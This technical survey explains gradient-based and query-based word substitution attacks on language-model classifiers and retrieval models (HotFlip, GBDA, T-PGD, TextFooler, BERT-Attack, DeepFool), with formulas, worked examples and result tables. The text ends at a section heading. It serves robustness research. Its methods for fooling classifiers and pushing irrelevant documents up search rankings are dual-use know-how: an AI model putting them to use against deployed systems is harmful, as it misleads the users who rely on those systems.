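# Gradient-based word substitution attacks on language models of different sizes

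## What is a word substitution attack, and how is its success measured?

A word substitution attack tries to make a language model misclassify a text it had classified correctly, by replacing some of the words while aiming to keep the meaning. For example, a sentiment classifier, which labels reviews as positive or negative, might label this invented film review positive: "A gentle story with a superb cast, and I enjoyed every minute." An attacker then replaces "superb" with "splendid" and "enjoyed" with "relished", and the classifier labels the review negative, although a human reader would notice only a slightly fussier style.

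In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Meng and Wattenhofer (2020) attacked a classifier by altering a glowing review of a short film. Changing "great" to "smashing" cut the classifier's probability for "positive" from 96% to 50%, and then changing "definitely" to "unquestionably" cut it to 16%. Sometimes changing one word is enough, as Morris, Lifland and colleagues showed in *TextAttack* (2020). A classifier built on BERT, a language model from Google, rated "Perfect performance by the actor" 99% positive, but rated it 100% negative when "spotless" replaced "perfect".

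Researchers use word substitution attacks to measure robustness, meaning how well a model's answers hold up when the wording changes but the meaning does not. Larger language models usually classify ordinary text more accurately, but they are not always more resistant to synonym substitutions. In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) attacked models of 60 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and found that resistance grew with size on some tasks but fluctuated or fell on others. A successful word substitution attack makes the model give a wrong label. The word "attack" can also refer to prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its safety training, which are a separate subject.

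Not every swap that flips the answer counts. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, give the example of changing "good" to "bad" in "this was a good movie": the sentiment really has changed, so the model ought to change its answer. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, write the attacker's task as two conditions:

f(x′) ≠ y and Sim(x, x′) ≥ ε

Here x is the original text, x′ the altered one, f(x′) the model's answer to it and y the correct label. Sim is a similarity score between 0 and 1, and ε is the lowest score allowed. Li and colleagues set ε at 0.84 and used a separate network, the Universal Sentence Encoder, to turn both texts into vectors and compare them. The attacker also needs a candidate set for each word, a list of allowed replacements, often those whose vectors are closest to the original word's in a table of word vectors. Words with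 nearby vectors are not necessarily synonyms, and researchers dispute how often the altered sentences keep their meaning.

### From words to gradients

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) describes T5, a family of Google models with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. A rare word may split into several tokens, so swapping one word can change how many tokens the model receives. The model then looks up each token's embedding in a table. The embedding is the vector of numbers that represents the token at the input, and in the 220-million-parameter T5 it has 768 numbers.

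The loss measures how wrong the model's answer is. For classification, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. In Meng and Wattenhofer's festival review, the two replacements would raise this loss from 0.04 to 0.69 and then to 1.84. The gradient is a vector that shows how the loss changes when each number in the input embeddings changes slightly. A news item of 44 tokens has 44 × 768 = 33,792 input numbers in that T5, and a single backward pass through the network computes the derivatives for all of them.

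For an image model, the gradient gives the attacker nearly everything needed. Pixel values vary almost continuously, so the attacker can change each one slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and the result is still an image. Words are discrete, and Meng and Wattenhofer point out that an arbitrary point in the input space is unlikely to correspond to any valid word, and that texts also vary in length. Replacing "great" with even the closest word means jumping from one embedding to another, while the gradient only describes how the loss changes near the starting point. A gradient-based attack on text therefore uses the gradient to make first-order estimates of how much each substitution would raise the loss, and these estimates can be wrong. *SEP-Attack* (2026) names tokenization, which varies from model to model, as another reason why image methods do not carry over directly.

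This assumes a white-box attack, in which the attacker can read the model's weights and compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) distinguishes soft-label attacks, in which the attacker sees the model's probabilities, from hard-label attacks, in which the attacker sees only the chosen label. Black-box attacks better match commercial services, which give outsiders only confidence levels or labels, as *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) notes. White-box attacks are suited to finding out how badly a model can fail. In a test with single-character edits, Ebrahimi and colleagues found their white-box attack much more damaging than a black-box attack, but the black-box attack was a weak one that queried the classifier with random character changes.

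### Two ways of getting a label out of a model

T5 is an encoder-decoder model. One network, the encoder, converts the whole input into a sequence of vectors, and a second network, the decoder, uses those vectors to generate the answer token by token. Decoder-only models, such as those in Meta's OPT and Llama families, use a single network to process the prompt and continue it. BERT has only an encoder, so it cannot generate text.

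An instruction-tuned model has had further training on many tasks phrased as written instructions. Flan-T5 is T5 after such training on 1,836 tasks, according to the catalogue *Transformer models* (2023), which lists five sizes from 80 million to 11 billion parameters. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) compares this phrasing with the original T5's. For a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the original T5's input is little more than the dataset tag "cb" and the two sentences. The instruction version includes the same sentences with the question "Does the premise entail the hypothesis?"

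The older way to classify with any of these networks is to attach a classification head. Meng, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks*, describe an encoder that turns the text into one vector h and a small network, the head, that turns h into a prediction. The head has one output per class, so a sentiment model can output only "positive" or "negative".

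The other way is to have the model write the label as a word, as T5 does. Its output layer scores all 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and training teaches it to score "entailment" or "contradiction" highest for the relevant task. The attacker therefore computes the gradient from a loss based on the probability of the label's tokens instead of a class score. Such a model can also output text that isn't one of the labels. Raffel and colleagues give the example of "hamburger" and count any such output as wrong, though they never saw this happen in their trained models. *PivotAttack* (2026) excludes inputs that large models such as Qwen and Gemma refused to answer. An attack that merely derails the output would therefore count as a success under Raffel and colleagues' rule, while *PivotAttack* leaves refusals out of the count.

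### The five datasets

Yang and colleagues ran their attacks on five standard English classification datasets, and most of the evidence on model size comes from these datasets. The lengths are their averages.

| Dataset | What the model must decide | Classes | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Whether a film review is positive or negative | 2 | 279 |
| SST-2 | Whether a single sentence from a film review is positive or negative | 2 | 20 |
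| MRPC | Whether two sentences from online news mean the same thing | 2 | 53 |
| AG News | Whether a news item concerns world affairs, sports, business or science and technology | 4 | 44 |
| DBpedia | Which of 14 topic categories an encyclopedia entry belongs to | 14 | 55 |

Text length and the number of classes may both affect how easily an attack succeeds. Meng and Wattenhofer got lower success on AG News than on IMDB. They suggested that a longer text gives the attack more words to replace and that a classifier with more than two classes is harder to fool, but they did not test the two explanations separately.

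### Four measurements and how they fit together

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that the model classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of inputs the model originally classified correctly that it misclassifies after the attack. The replacement rate is the share of an input's words that the attack changes, averaged over inputs.

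The first three are not independent. Suppose a model gets a share c of the inputs right and the attack overturns a share s of those. The share still right is c(1 − s), and that is the accuracy under attack. Rearranging gives

ASR = (clean accuracy − accuracy under attack) / clean accuracy

The identity holds as long as the attack alters only the inputs that the model first classified correctly. This is the usual procedure, and *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020), for example, follows it when computing accuracy after an attack.

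For T5-3b, the T5 with 3 billion parameters, Yang and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 0.9146 on IMDB film reviews and an accuracy under attack of 0.3259. The attack success rate (ASR) is therefore (0.9146 − 0.3259) / 0.9146 = 0.644. Out of 10,000 reviews, the model would classify 9,146 correctly before the attack and 3,259 after it, so the attack would overturn 5,887 of the 9,146 correct answers, or about 64%. Accuracy under attack is well below the 0.5 expected from guessing between two labels because the attack searches each review for changes that produce an error, rather than making changes at random.

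Dividing by clean accuracy keeps a model's ordinary mistakes from counting as successful attacks, and Meng and colleagues give this as their reason for counting only correctly classified examples. *TextDecepter* (2020) instead uses the difference between the two accuracies as the attack success rate. By that definition, T5-3b would score 0.589, nearly the same as the 0.60 for a model that starts at 60% accuracy and loses every correct answer. Comparing success rates from different papers therefore requires checking how each paper defines them.

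The identity also helps catch errors. For T5-11b on AG News, Yang and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 0.9212, an accuracy under attack of 0.8469 and an ASR of 0.1531. The first two figures imply an ASR of 0.081. The reported ASR equals 1 − 0.8469, so someone probably subtracted the accuracy under attack from 1 without accounting for clean accuracy. But if the ASR is the original measurement, the accuracy under attack should be about 0.780. The table alone does not provide enough information to determine which figure is correct.

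### Why one success rate is not enough

On AG News, Yang and colleagues report nearly equal attack success rates for T5-3b (0.210) and Llama-7b (0.216). But the attack changed 18.3% of the words to fool T5-3b and 8.6% to fool Llama-7b, or about eight words versus four in an average 44-word item. Meng and colleagues interpret a higher replacement rate as a sign of greater robustness. By that measure, T5-3b is more robust here, although the two models are about equally robust by success rate alone.

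A low replacement rate can mean that a model is fragile, but it can also mean that a fairly robust model has a few weak spots left. Meng and Wattenhofer average the rate over successful attacks only, so an input no longer counts once the model resists the attack on it. They tested adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked examples with their correct labels. The attack's success rate gradually dropped, while the replacement rate first rose and then began to fall. Their explanation is that the model first learned to resist the heavily altered examples, which left the lightly altered ones in the average.

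ASR also depends on how much the attacker may change. Li and colleagues complain that most attacks set no limit on the share of altered words and sometimes replace every word in a sentence to ensure success. They capped the share at 30% for AG News and 10% for IMDB, which by their word counts allows about 13 words in a news item and 21 in a review. Accuracy under attack also fell as they enlarged the candidate set, levelling off at around 50 synonyms per word. Other papers cap the number of altered words instead. Meng and colleagues set a limit of 20 for their own attack, which is 45% of an average AG News item but only 7% of an average IMDB review, so the cap can partly explain a gap in ASR between two datasets.

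The choice of attack can matter even more. Morris and colleagues attacked a small LSTM (an older kind of network that reads text in sequence) trained on 3,000 SST-2 examples. It classified 77.3% of clean examples correctly. TextFooler, a black-box synonym attack, reduced its accuracy to 2.2%, while the word-level version of HotFlip reduced it to 64.6%. By the identity, the success rates were 97% and 16%. HotFlip did far worse despite having white-box access to the gradients, probably because its strict rules on replacements leave almost no candidates. In their original test of the word-level method, Ebrahimi and colleagues could fool a different classifier on only 2% of the sentences it had classified correctly, using one or two swaps.

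A measured attack success rate (ASR) is thus a lower bound on a model's vulnerability to the substitutions the rules allow. One valid replacement that flips the answer proves the weakness exists, but a failed attack shows only that one search, with its own candidate set and cap, found nothing. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) therefore recommends reporting failures together with the search procedure that produced them.

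## How does a gradient point to a damaging replacement?

An attacker who may use 50 synonyms for each word of a 44-word news item has 2,200 single replacements to choose from. Running the target model on all 2,200 altered texts would reveal the most damaging one, but the attacker would need another round of runs for each further replacement. HotFlip, the method of Ebrahimi and colleagues, estimates the effect of every replacement from one run of the model and one gradient computation. This takes little computation because HotFlip approximates the loss as linear, but the estimates are inaccurate where the loss curves. Later gradient-based attacks differ largely in how they handle this inaccuracy.

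### The first-order estimate

Ebrahimi and colleagues start from one-hot vectors. A one-hot vector has an entry for every symbol in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the symbol that is present and 0 everywhere else. Replacing symbol a with symbol b at position i lowers entry a by 1 and raises entry b by 1. If the loss J were a straight line, it would change by the difference between two derivatives:

ΔJ ≈ ∂J/∂xᵢ(b) − ∂J/∂xᵢ(a)

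In a language model, the one-hot vector only serves to pick a row of the embedding table. By the chain rule, the derivative for entry b is then the dot product gᵢ · e(b), where gᵢ is the gradient at position i and e(b) is the embedding of b. (A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results.) That gives the form most convenient for word substitution:

ΔJ ≈ gᵢ · (e(b) − e(a))

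*CamoDocs* (2026), which describes an attack on systems that look up documents before answering, derives the same expression as a first-order Taylor expansion around the current embedding. At a single position, gᵢ · e(a) is the same for every candidate, so the attacker can rank candidates by gᵢ · e(b) alone. To compare replacements at different positions, the attacker needs the full difference, gᵢ · e(b) − gᵢ · e(a).

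The attacker runs a forward pass on the text to get the loss, then a backward pass to get the gradient at every position. Multiplying the gradients by the embedding table estimates a score for every possible replacement at once. For a 44-token item and T5's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, these two passes give 1,408,000 estimates, whereas exact scores would take one forward pass for each replacement.

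Gradients save much less computation when the attack is limited to synonyms. With 50 candidates per word, scoring every substitution exactly takes 2,200 forward passes per round, which is slow but possible. This is one reason attacks that don't use gradients can compete with HotFlip at word substitution.

### A small example

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the gradient at some position is (0.8, −0.6) and the current word's embedding is (0.2, 0.1). The attacker has three candidate replacements.

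| Candidate | Embedding | Step from the current word | Estimated rise in loss | Cosine similarity to the current word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0.0) | (0.3, −0.1) | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| B | (0.1, −0.3) | (−0.1, −0.4) | 0.16 | −0.14 |
| C | (0.9, 0.9) | (0.7, 0.8) | 0.08 | 0.95 |

For A, the estimate is 0.8 × 0.3 + (−0.6) × (−0.1) = 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30. C is much further from the current word, but its estimate is only 0.56 − 0.48 = 0.08, because the fall along its second coordinate cancels most of the rise along its first.

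The last column helps preserve the meaning. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. With a minimum of 0.8, the attack discards B and picks A. If A were not on the list, the attack would have to pick C, with an estimate of 0.08, even though B's estimate is twice as high. A constraint on meaning can lower the best available estimate but cannot raise it.

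### Choosing several replacements

One replacement is often not enough to change the model's answer. A greedy search makes the best-scoring replacement, recomputes the gradient on the altered text, and repeats until the answer changes or the budget runs out. It can miss the best combination because it chooses each replacement without considering later ones. Suppose replacement X raises the loss by 0.5 and Y by 0.4, but the best follow-up adds 0.3 after X and 0.9 after Y. Greedy search picks X and raises the loss by 0.8 in total, while starting with Y would have raised it by 1.3.

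Beam search guards against this by keeping the b most promising altered texts at each step instead of one. Ebrahimi and colleagues score a sequence of changes by adding up the estimates, each computed after the earlier changes have been made. For at most r changes, the search needs O(br) forward passes and as many backward passes. Exact scoring would need O(brL|V|) forward passes, where L is the number of positions in the text and |V| the number of symbols in the vocabulary. With b = 10, r = 4 and the 44-token news item, beam search with estimates needs about 40 passes in each direction, while exact scoring needs 56 million forward passes. Limiting the exact search to 50 synonyms per word reduces this to 88,000.

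Ebrahimi and colleagues used beam search with a beam width of 10 to make a news classifier mislabel more than 90% of the items with at least 90% confidence. Greedy search did worse, especially when they required such high confidence.

How a search divides its tests among positions also matters. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024) criticises a version of HotFlip, common in attacks on search systems, that tests candidates at only one randomly drawn position at a time. If none of them helps, the next draw may land on the same position and repeat the same tests. For a 30-token text and a budget of 150 tests, the paper proposes testing the five best candidates at every position rather than the 150 best at one, because the 150th-best is unlikely to be worth a test.

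### Why long jumps mislead the estimate

A replacement word may lie too far from the current word for the gradient to predict the change in loss accurately. In the example, the step to C is 1.06 long and the step to A only 0.32. Suppose the loss curves upward, with a second derivative of 1 in every direction. The next term of the Taylor expansion adds half the squared length of each step, which is 0.05 for A and 0.565 for C. The true rise in loss is 0.35 for A and 0.645 for C, so the attack has picked the wrong word by choosing A. If the loss curves downward by the same amount, C lowers the loss by 0.485 and makes the model more certain of the right answer. The cosine filter does not exclude C, because C points in nearly the same direction as the current word and differs mainly in being much longer.

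Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!*, raise this objection against all attacks that use the gradient once to pick a word from the vocabulary. Attackers usually address it by running the model on each of the candidates with the best estimates and keeping the one that does the most damage. In the example, two extra forward passes would show whether A or C does more damage. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) uses this method on GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. At each chosen position, it shortlists the 50 tokens with the largest estimated rise in loss and makes a replacement only if the measured loss goes up.

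Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019), in *White-to-Black*, measured how much such checks help. They attacked a classifier that detects toxic comments by changing single characters in the comments. They compared plain HotFlip at three beam widths with HotFlip+, which prunes candidates by gradient and then runs the model on the rest. The times below are relative to greedy search. The third column excludes the about 15% of comments that consist mostly of repeated profanities, because they need many changes.

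| Search | Average changes needed | Average changes, without repeated profanities | Time per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip, greedy | 13.8 | 2.24 | 1.0 |
| HotFlip, beam of 5 | 4.6 | 2.18 | 1.2 |
| HotFlip, beam of 10 | 4.5 | 2.16 | 2.3 |
| HotFlip+, beam of 3 | 3.2 | 1.66 | 6.5 |

On the ordinary comments, widening the beam from 1 to 10 reduced the number of changes needed by less than 0.1, while checking the estimates against the model reduced it by about 0.5, even with a narrower beam. Errors in the estimates therefore seem to have added more changes on these comments than the narrow search did. A wide beam helped on the comments full of profanities, where the attack has to make many changes. It also added little running time, because greedy search is faster per change but needs three times as many changes.

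The estimate is useful only if the gradients are informative. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) describes classifiers with deliberately misleading gradients. On the original sentiment model, HotFlip could change the prediction for 31.7% of examples by replacing one token. On a model whose gradients pointed to the first token of the text, the attack typically wasted its first change there, and 31.4% of examples took two changes. On another, whose gradients pointed to stop words (function words such as "the"), HotFlip tried those before it reached the words that mattered. A researcher who allowed only one change would have mistaken the altered models for more robust ones. In this problem, called gradient masking, damaging replacements still exist, but the gradient no longer leads to them.

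### HotFlip on characters and on words

Ebrahimi and colleagues designed HotFlip for models that read text character by character. Their main target was a network trained on AG News. The attack could change up to 10% of an item's characters, but it accepted a change only if the result was not an existing word. For example, changing "mood" to "mooP" made the network classify a report on Soweto's centenary as science and technology instead of world news. At the lowest confidence level they plotted, successful attacks changed 4.18% of the characters on average.

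The attack succeeded in 98.16% of cases when there was no requirement on confidence. Ebrahimi and colleagues then tried adversarial training, with HotFlip examples that altered a fifth of the characters in each training text. The attack's success rate fell to 69.32%, and the error rate on clean text fell from 8.27% to 7.65%. Training on random character changes lowered the success rate only to 95.63%, and adding noise to the embeddings lowered it to 87.43%. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the attack's remaining success to a shortcut that made adversarial training practical. They computed one gradient per training text and made all the changes at once, while the attack at test time used a full beam search.

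Words turned out much harder to attack. For a sentiment classifier trained on SST, the collection of film-review sentences from which SST-2 comes, the researchers allowed a replacement only if

- the two words' embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8,
- both words were the same part of speech, and
- the original was not a stop word and the replacement not just another form of the same word.

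Under these rules, the attack produced only 41 successful examples, the 2% success rate mentioned earlier. In one, a scornful review said "Enigma" was a good name for such an obtuse film, and changing "good" to "terrific" flipped the predicted label. The error makes some sense, because the replacement adds stronger praise to an otherwise negative review.

The drop from 98% to 2% is weak evidence about how well gradients work on words, because the two experiments used different classifiers, different tasks and, most importantly, different candidate sets. A character model accepts any string, and a single typo can move a word's internal representation a long way. After "local" was changed to "loral", for example, the nearest words in the attacked model were "moral" and "coral". Substitutions in a word model are limited to words it knows, and the three rules exclude nearly all of those. Ebrahimi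 and colleagues concluded that such attacks pose less of a threat to word-level models, which was too optimistic, since later attacks with looser rules did far more damage.

### Optimising a distribution over words

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduces GBDA, an attack that avoids the long jump by choosing words only at the end. GBDA assigns every position in the text a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary and gradually adjusts the probabilities.

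1. The attacker sets up a table of scores, with a row for each position and a column for each token, and a softmax function turns each row into probabilities. At the start, the original token has a score of 12 or 15 and all others have 0. In a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, this gives the original token a probability of 84% or 99%.
2. Drawing tokens from these probabilities would break the gradient, because a tiny change in a score usually leaves the drawn token as it was. The attack uses the Gumbel-softmax instead. It adds random noise to each score, divides by a number called the temperature and applies the softmax. The result is a set of weights that leans towards one token, more strongly the lower the temperature, and that changes smoothly with the scores.
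3. The target model receives the weighted average of the token embeddings. With a weight of 0.6 on the current word of the earlier example and 0.4 on candidate A, the input would be (0.32, 0.06), which belongs to no word.
4. The attacker computes a loss, and an optimiser adjusts the scores to reduce it. This happens 100 times, with ten random samples each time.
5. Only then does the attacker draw real tokens from the final probabilities, up to 100 texts, and stops at the first one that the target model misclassifies.

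The loss in step 4 has three parts:

max(margin + κ, 0) + λ₁ · (fluency penalty) + λ₂ · (1 − similarity)

The margin is the model's score for the right answer minus its highest score for a wrong one, so the first part reaches zero once a wrong answer leads by κ. The fluency penalty is the negative log-probability that a separate language model gives to the text. For similarity, Guo and colleagues use BERTScore, which compares the two texts token by token using vectors that reflect each token's context. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much fluency and similarity count relative to damage.

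GBDA cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5% on AG News, from 93.0% to 3.0% on IMDB and from 99.2% to 7.1% on DBpedia. Results for GPT-2 classifiers were similar. The texts also worked on models not used in the optimisation. Guo and colleagues optimised the distributions on GPT-2, then drew samples and tried them on BERT until one succeeded, using only BERT's predicted labels. BERT's accuracy on AG News fell to 8.8%, after an average of 107 queries.

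They compare this with 10.6% and 213 queries for the black-box attack BERT-Attack, but the comparison is unreliable. Their query count leaves out all the optimisation on GPT-2. The BERT-Attack figures also exactly match those in its own paper, where the BERT under attack had a clean accuracy of 94.2%, so the two attacks were probably not run on the same model.

Unlike single flips, GBDA can change several positions together, and it weighs damage against fluency at every step instead of filtering afterwards. It also needs much more computation. A 44-token text requires 1.4 million scores, and each round runs a similarity model and a fluency model as well as the target. An example takes about 20 seconds, which Guo and colleagues say is comparable to BERT-Attack. The attack can only replace tokens, not insert or delete them. It has no list of synonyms, and a penalty discourages bad replacements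 but doesn't forbid them. In one AG News item, the attack changed accession talks with Turkey into talks with Barcelona, and the model changed its label from world news to business. The new sentence is fluent but reports a different event. Without the fluency penalty, the output was worse, with fragments such as "accessrage".

### Small steps through embedding space

Yuan and colleagues address their objection to long jumps with T-PGD, which adapts projected gradient descent, a standard attack on image classifiers. Their attacker trains a local copy of BERT on the task and computes all gradients on that copy. The attacker needs only labels from the target model.

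The attack hides one random word and adds a little noise to the text's embeddings. The local model processes the altered embeddings up to one of its middle or upper layers, and a masked language model's head turns the result back into words. This head is the output layer BERT used to predict hidden words in its original training, so it tends to produce words that fit the context. If the decoded text is new and closer to the original than the earlier attempts, the attacker tries it on the target model. If the label does not change, the attacker computes the gradient on the local model, moves the embeddings a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and runs the new embeddings through the same steps.

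The next cycle starts from the shifted embeddings, not the embeddings of the decoded words. A single step is often too small to change any word, so restarting from the decoded words would discard its effect. Accumulated steps eventually shift the embeddings enough for the head to decode a different word. Because the attack recomputes the gradient each cycle, it can follow curvature in the loss that HotFlip's linear approximation would miss. An additional term in the loss favors embeddings from which the head can still reconstruct the original text. A check against WordNet, a dictionary database, removes antonyms.

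Yuan and colleagues attacked BERT on 1,000 correctly classified examples per dataset. T-PGD succeeded on 97.0% of the SST-2 examples and 94.5% of the AG News examples. BERT-Attack reached 90.4% and 81.3%, and GBDA, run in the same labels-only setting, reached 57.2% and 77.7%. GBDA's AG News figure is well below the 91% implied by Guo and colleagues' own transfer test, which shows how much such results depend on the setup.

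In the most useful experiment, random noise of the same average size and spread replaces the gradient steps. The success rate on SST-2 dropped from 97.0% to 47.5%, and the altered sentences were less similar to the originals, so the direction of the gradient matters a good deal. But nearly half of the attacks succeeded without it, so decoding randomly perturbed embeddings and trying the results on the target is a fairly strong attack by itself.

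T-PGD changes fewer words than competing attacks but queries the target model more often than most of them. Against XLNet, another classifier of BERT's generation, it altered 14.8% of the words in SST-2 sentences and used 211 queries, while BERT-Attack altered 23.8% and used 67. A shorter version of T-PGD used 90 queries and still succeeded 89% of the time. The attacker also lacks direct control over the wording, because the head may decode a word that no synonym list would contain. Three human judges assigned the correct sentiment to 92% of the original sentences, 68% of those altered by T-PGD and 48% of those altered by BERT-Attack. Part of the measured success therefore comes from sentences whose sentiment is no longer clear.

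An attack can also use the gradient to estimate how far the text is from the boundary between two answers. Meng and Wattenhofer's geometric attack does this with DeepFool, a method from image research.

### Attacks that query the model instead

Black-box attacks have to find out by trial which words matter. TextFooler, introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), deletes each word in turn and records how much the model's score for the correct label drops. It then works through the words from the largest drop to the smallest, skipping stop words. For each word, it takes up to 50 of the nearest words with a cosine similarity above 0.7 from a table of vectors designed for finding synonyms. It discards candidates that are a different part of speech or that change the sentence too much according to the Universal Sentence Encoder, then runs the model on the rest. If any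 of them change the model's answer, the attack picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original. Otherwise, it makes the replacement that lowers the correct label's score the most and moves on to the next word.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) follows the same plan, but ranks words by masking them instead of deleting them and gets its candidate replacements from BERT. The attacker feeds BERT the whole sentence and takes the most probable words at each position. The word under attack stays visible, because if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", BERT would score "dog" just as highly. BERT's predictions do not separate synonyms from antonyms, so for sentiment tasks the attack filters out antonyms with a dictionary. One pass through BERT supplies candidates for the entire text, and they suit the context better than words from a fixed table.

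Li, Ma and colleagues compared the two attacks on BERT classifiers with clean accuracies of 94.2% on AG News and 90.9% on IMDB.

| Dataset | Attack | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | TextFooler | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| AG News | BERT-Attack | 10.6% | 15.4% | 213 |
| IMDB | TextFooler | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| IMDB | BERT-Attack | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 |

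Jin and colleagues remark that finding the important words would be trivial with access to gradients. By their numbers, this would save only 19% of TextFooler's queries on an average IMDB review, since ranking uses one query for each of the 215 words, out of 1,134 queries in total. The rest test replacements. To reduce those as well, the attacker would have to use the gradient to shortlist replacements, which would introduce the errors of the first-order estimate. TextFooler avoids these errors by measuring the effect of every candidate it considers.

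This helps explain how a black-box attack, TextFooler, could beat the word-level HotFlip in the test by Morris and colleagues (97% success against 16%). TextFooler had both looser rules and exact measurements, and the result does not show how much each contributed. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) criticise researchers who propose a new search algorithm, change the allowed replacements at the same time and then credit the algorithm. After testing black-box algorithms with the same allowed replacements, they recommend greedy search with a word ranking for long texts or when time is short, and otherwise beam search or particle swarm optimisation, in which many candidate texts evolve in parallel.

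The same caution applies to a recent result in favour of gradients. *WADBERT* (2026) tests a detector of malicious web requests against five attacks. A2T-MLM, which ranks words by gradient, had the highest success rate on both datasets, ahead of TextFooler, BERT-Attack and two other black-box methods. *WADBERT* suggests the gradient ranking as a possible explanation, but the five attacks also generate their candidate replacements in different ways, which could also explain the difference. The paper warns against comparing A2T-MLM's query count with the others', because the count leaves out the gradient computations.

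### Gradient-guided replacement in recent work

By 2025, TextFooler and a related black-box attack called BAE had become the standard baselines for word substitution, according to *destroR* (2025), a study of classifiers for Bangla. The HotFlip estimate is still used, often for purposes other than fooling a classifier. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses it as a defence, altering tokens in a model's written-out reasoning so that a smaller model trained on the text performs worse. At each step, the method makes the replacement with the highest estimate across all positions and tokens.

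*SentAttack* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to word substitution. It targets a retrieval model, which turns queries and documents into vectors and returns the documents whose vectors lie closest to the query's. The attacker wants an irrelevant document to appear among the top results. Because the attacker sees only the ranked list, the researchers first train a BERT model to imitate the rankings and take the gradients from this surrogate. The length of the gradient at each token determines which tokens to replace, and the dot product of the gradient with each synonym's embedding determines the replacement. A beam search keeps the three best versions of the document.

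As printed, the selection rule has the wrong sign. It picks the synonym with the largest dot product in order to lower the attack's objective, but by the first-order estimate a larger dot product raises it. The researchers presumably used the negative gradient in practice, since the attack works. One variant changed the document only by substituting gradient-guided synonyms. It moved 47.2% of documents ranked between 101st and 200th into the top ten, and 15.6% of those ranked below 1,000th. A simpler synonym attack, which chooses words by how distinctive they are for the query, moved 16.0% and 4.2%. The full method, which also appends a relevant document to the target document, moved 55.4% and 34.9%.

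In the attack Wei and colleagues tested, the choice of permitted synonyms mattered more than having the target's exact gradients. On a set of shorter passages, raising the minimum similarity between a word and its synonym from 0.80 to 0.90 cut the share of documents that the full attack lifted into the top 1,000 from 64.7% to 38.4%. Using gradients from the real retrieval model instead of the surrogate raised the share of the longer documents that reached the top ten only from 35.2% to 38.8%.

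## How is the attack run on T5 and other models that answer in text?

Most of the evidence on T5 comes from an attack that Yang and colleagues adapted from Meng and Wattenhofer's geometric attack. The original targeted small classifiers with a classification head. Its central idea came from DeepFool, a method of searching for the smallest change to an image that alters a classifier's answer. The adaptation keeps the original's outline, but several steps in the published description are ambiguous.

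### DeepFool's distance to the boundary

The decision boundary between two answers is the set of inputs for which the model scores both equally, so the margin there is zero. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, define a classifier's robustness at an input as the distance to the nearest boundary. This distance is easy to calculate if the margin m is a linear function of the input x, because then the boundary is flat and the margin's gradient w is the same everywhere. Moving straight against the gradient lowers the margin by ‖w‖, the length of w, for each unit of distance. The input therefore reaches the boundary after a distance of

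m(x) / ‖w‖

and the step that takes it there is −m(x) · w / ‖w‖². With a margin of 2 and a gradient of (3, 4), whose length is 5, the distance is 0.4 and the step is (−0.24, −0.32).

The margin of a neural network is not linear, but DeepFool treats it as linear around the current input, takes the step, recomputes the margin and gradient at the new point, and repeats until the answer changes. Suppose the margin is x² − 1 and the input is x = 3. The boundary is at x = 1, so the true distance is 2. The first step is 8/6 = 1.33, and two more steps add 0.53 and 0.13, for a total of 1.99. Because the steps can end just short of the boundary, as they do here, DeepFool multiplies the total by 1.02, which gives 2.03 and crosses it. On image classifiers, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that fewer than three steps were usually enough.

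When there are more than two possible answers, DeepFool computes the distance to each wrong answer's boundary and moves towards the closest one, which may not belong to the wrong answer with the highest score. Suppose a classifier scores "world news" 2.0 above "business", with a gradient of length 5, and 1.5 above "sports", with a gradient of length 2.5. Dividing each score gap by its gradient length gives a distance of 0.4 for "business" and 0.6 for "sports", so DeepFool moves towards "business" even though "sports" has the higher score.

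To fool GoogLeNet, an image classifier, DeepFool needed a change averaging 0.19% of the image's size, with both measured as vector lengths. A cruder method that takes a single gradient step needed 4.7%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also trained a network on attacked images and then measured its robustness with both methods. The cruder method exaggerated the improvement and did not show an initial loss of robustness, so a weak attack can mislead researchers about how a model's robustness has changed.

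### Turning the distance into a word replacement

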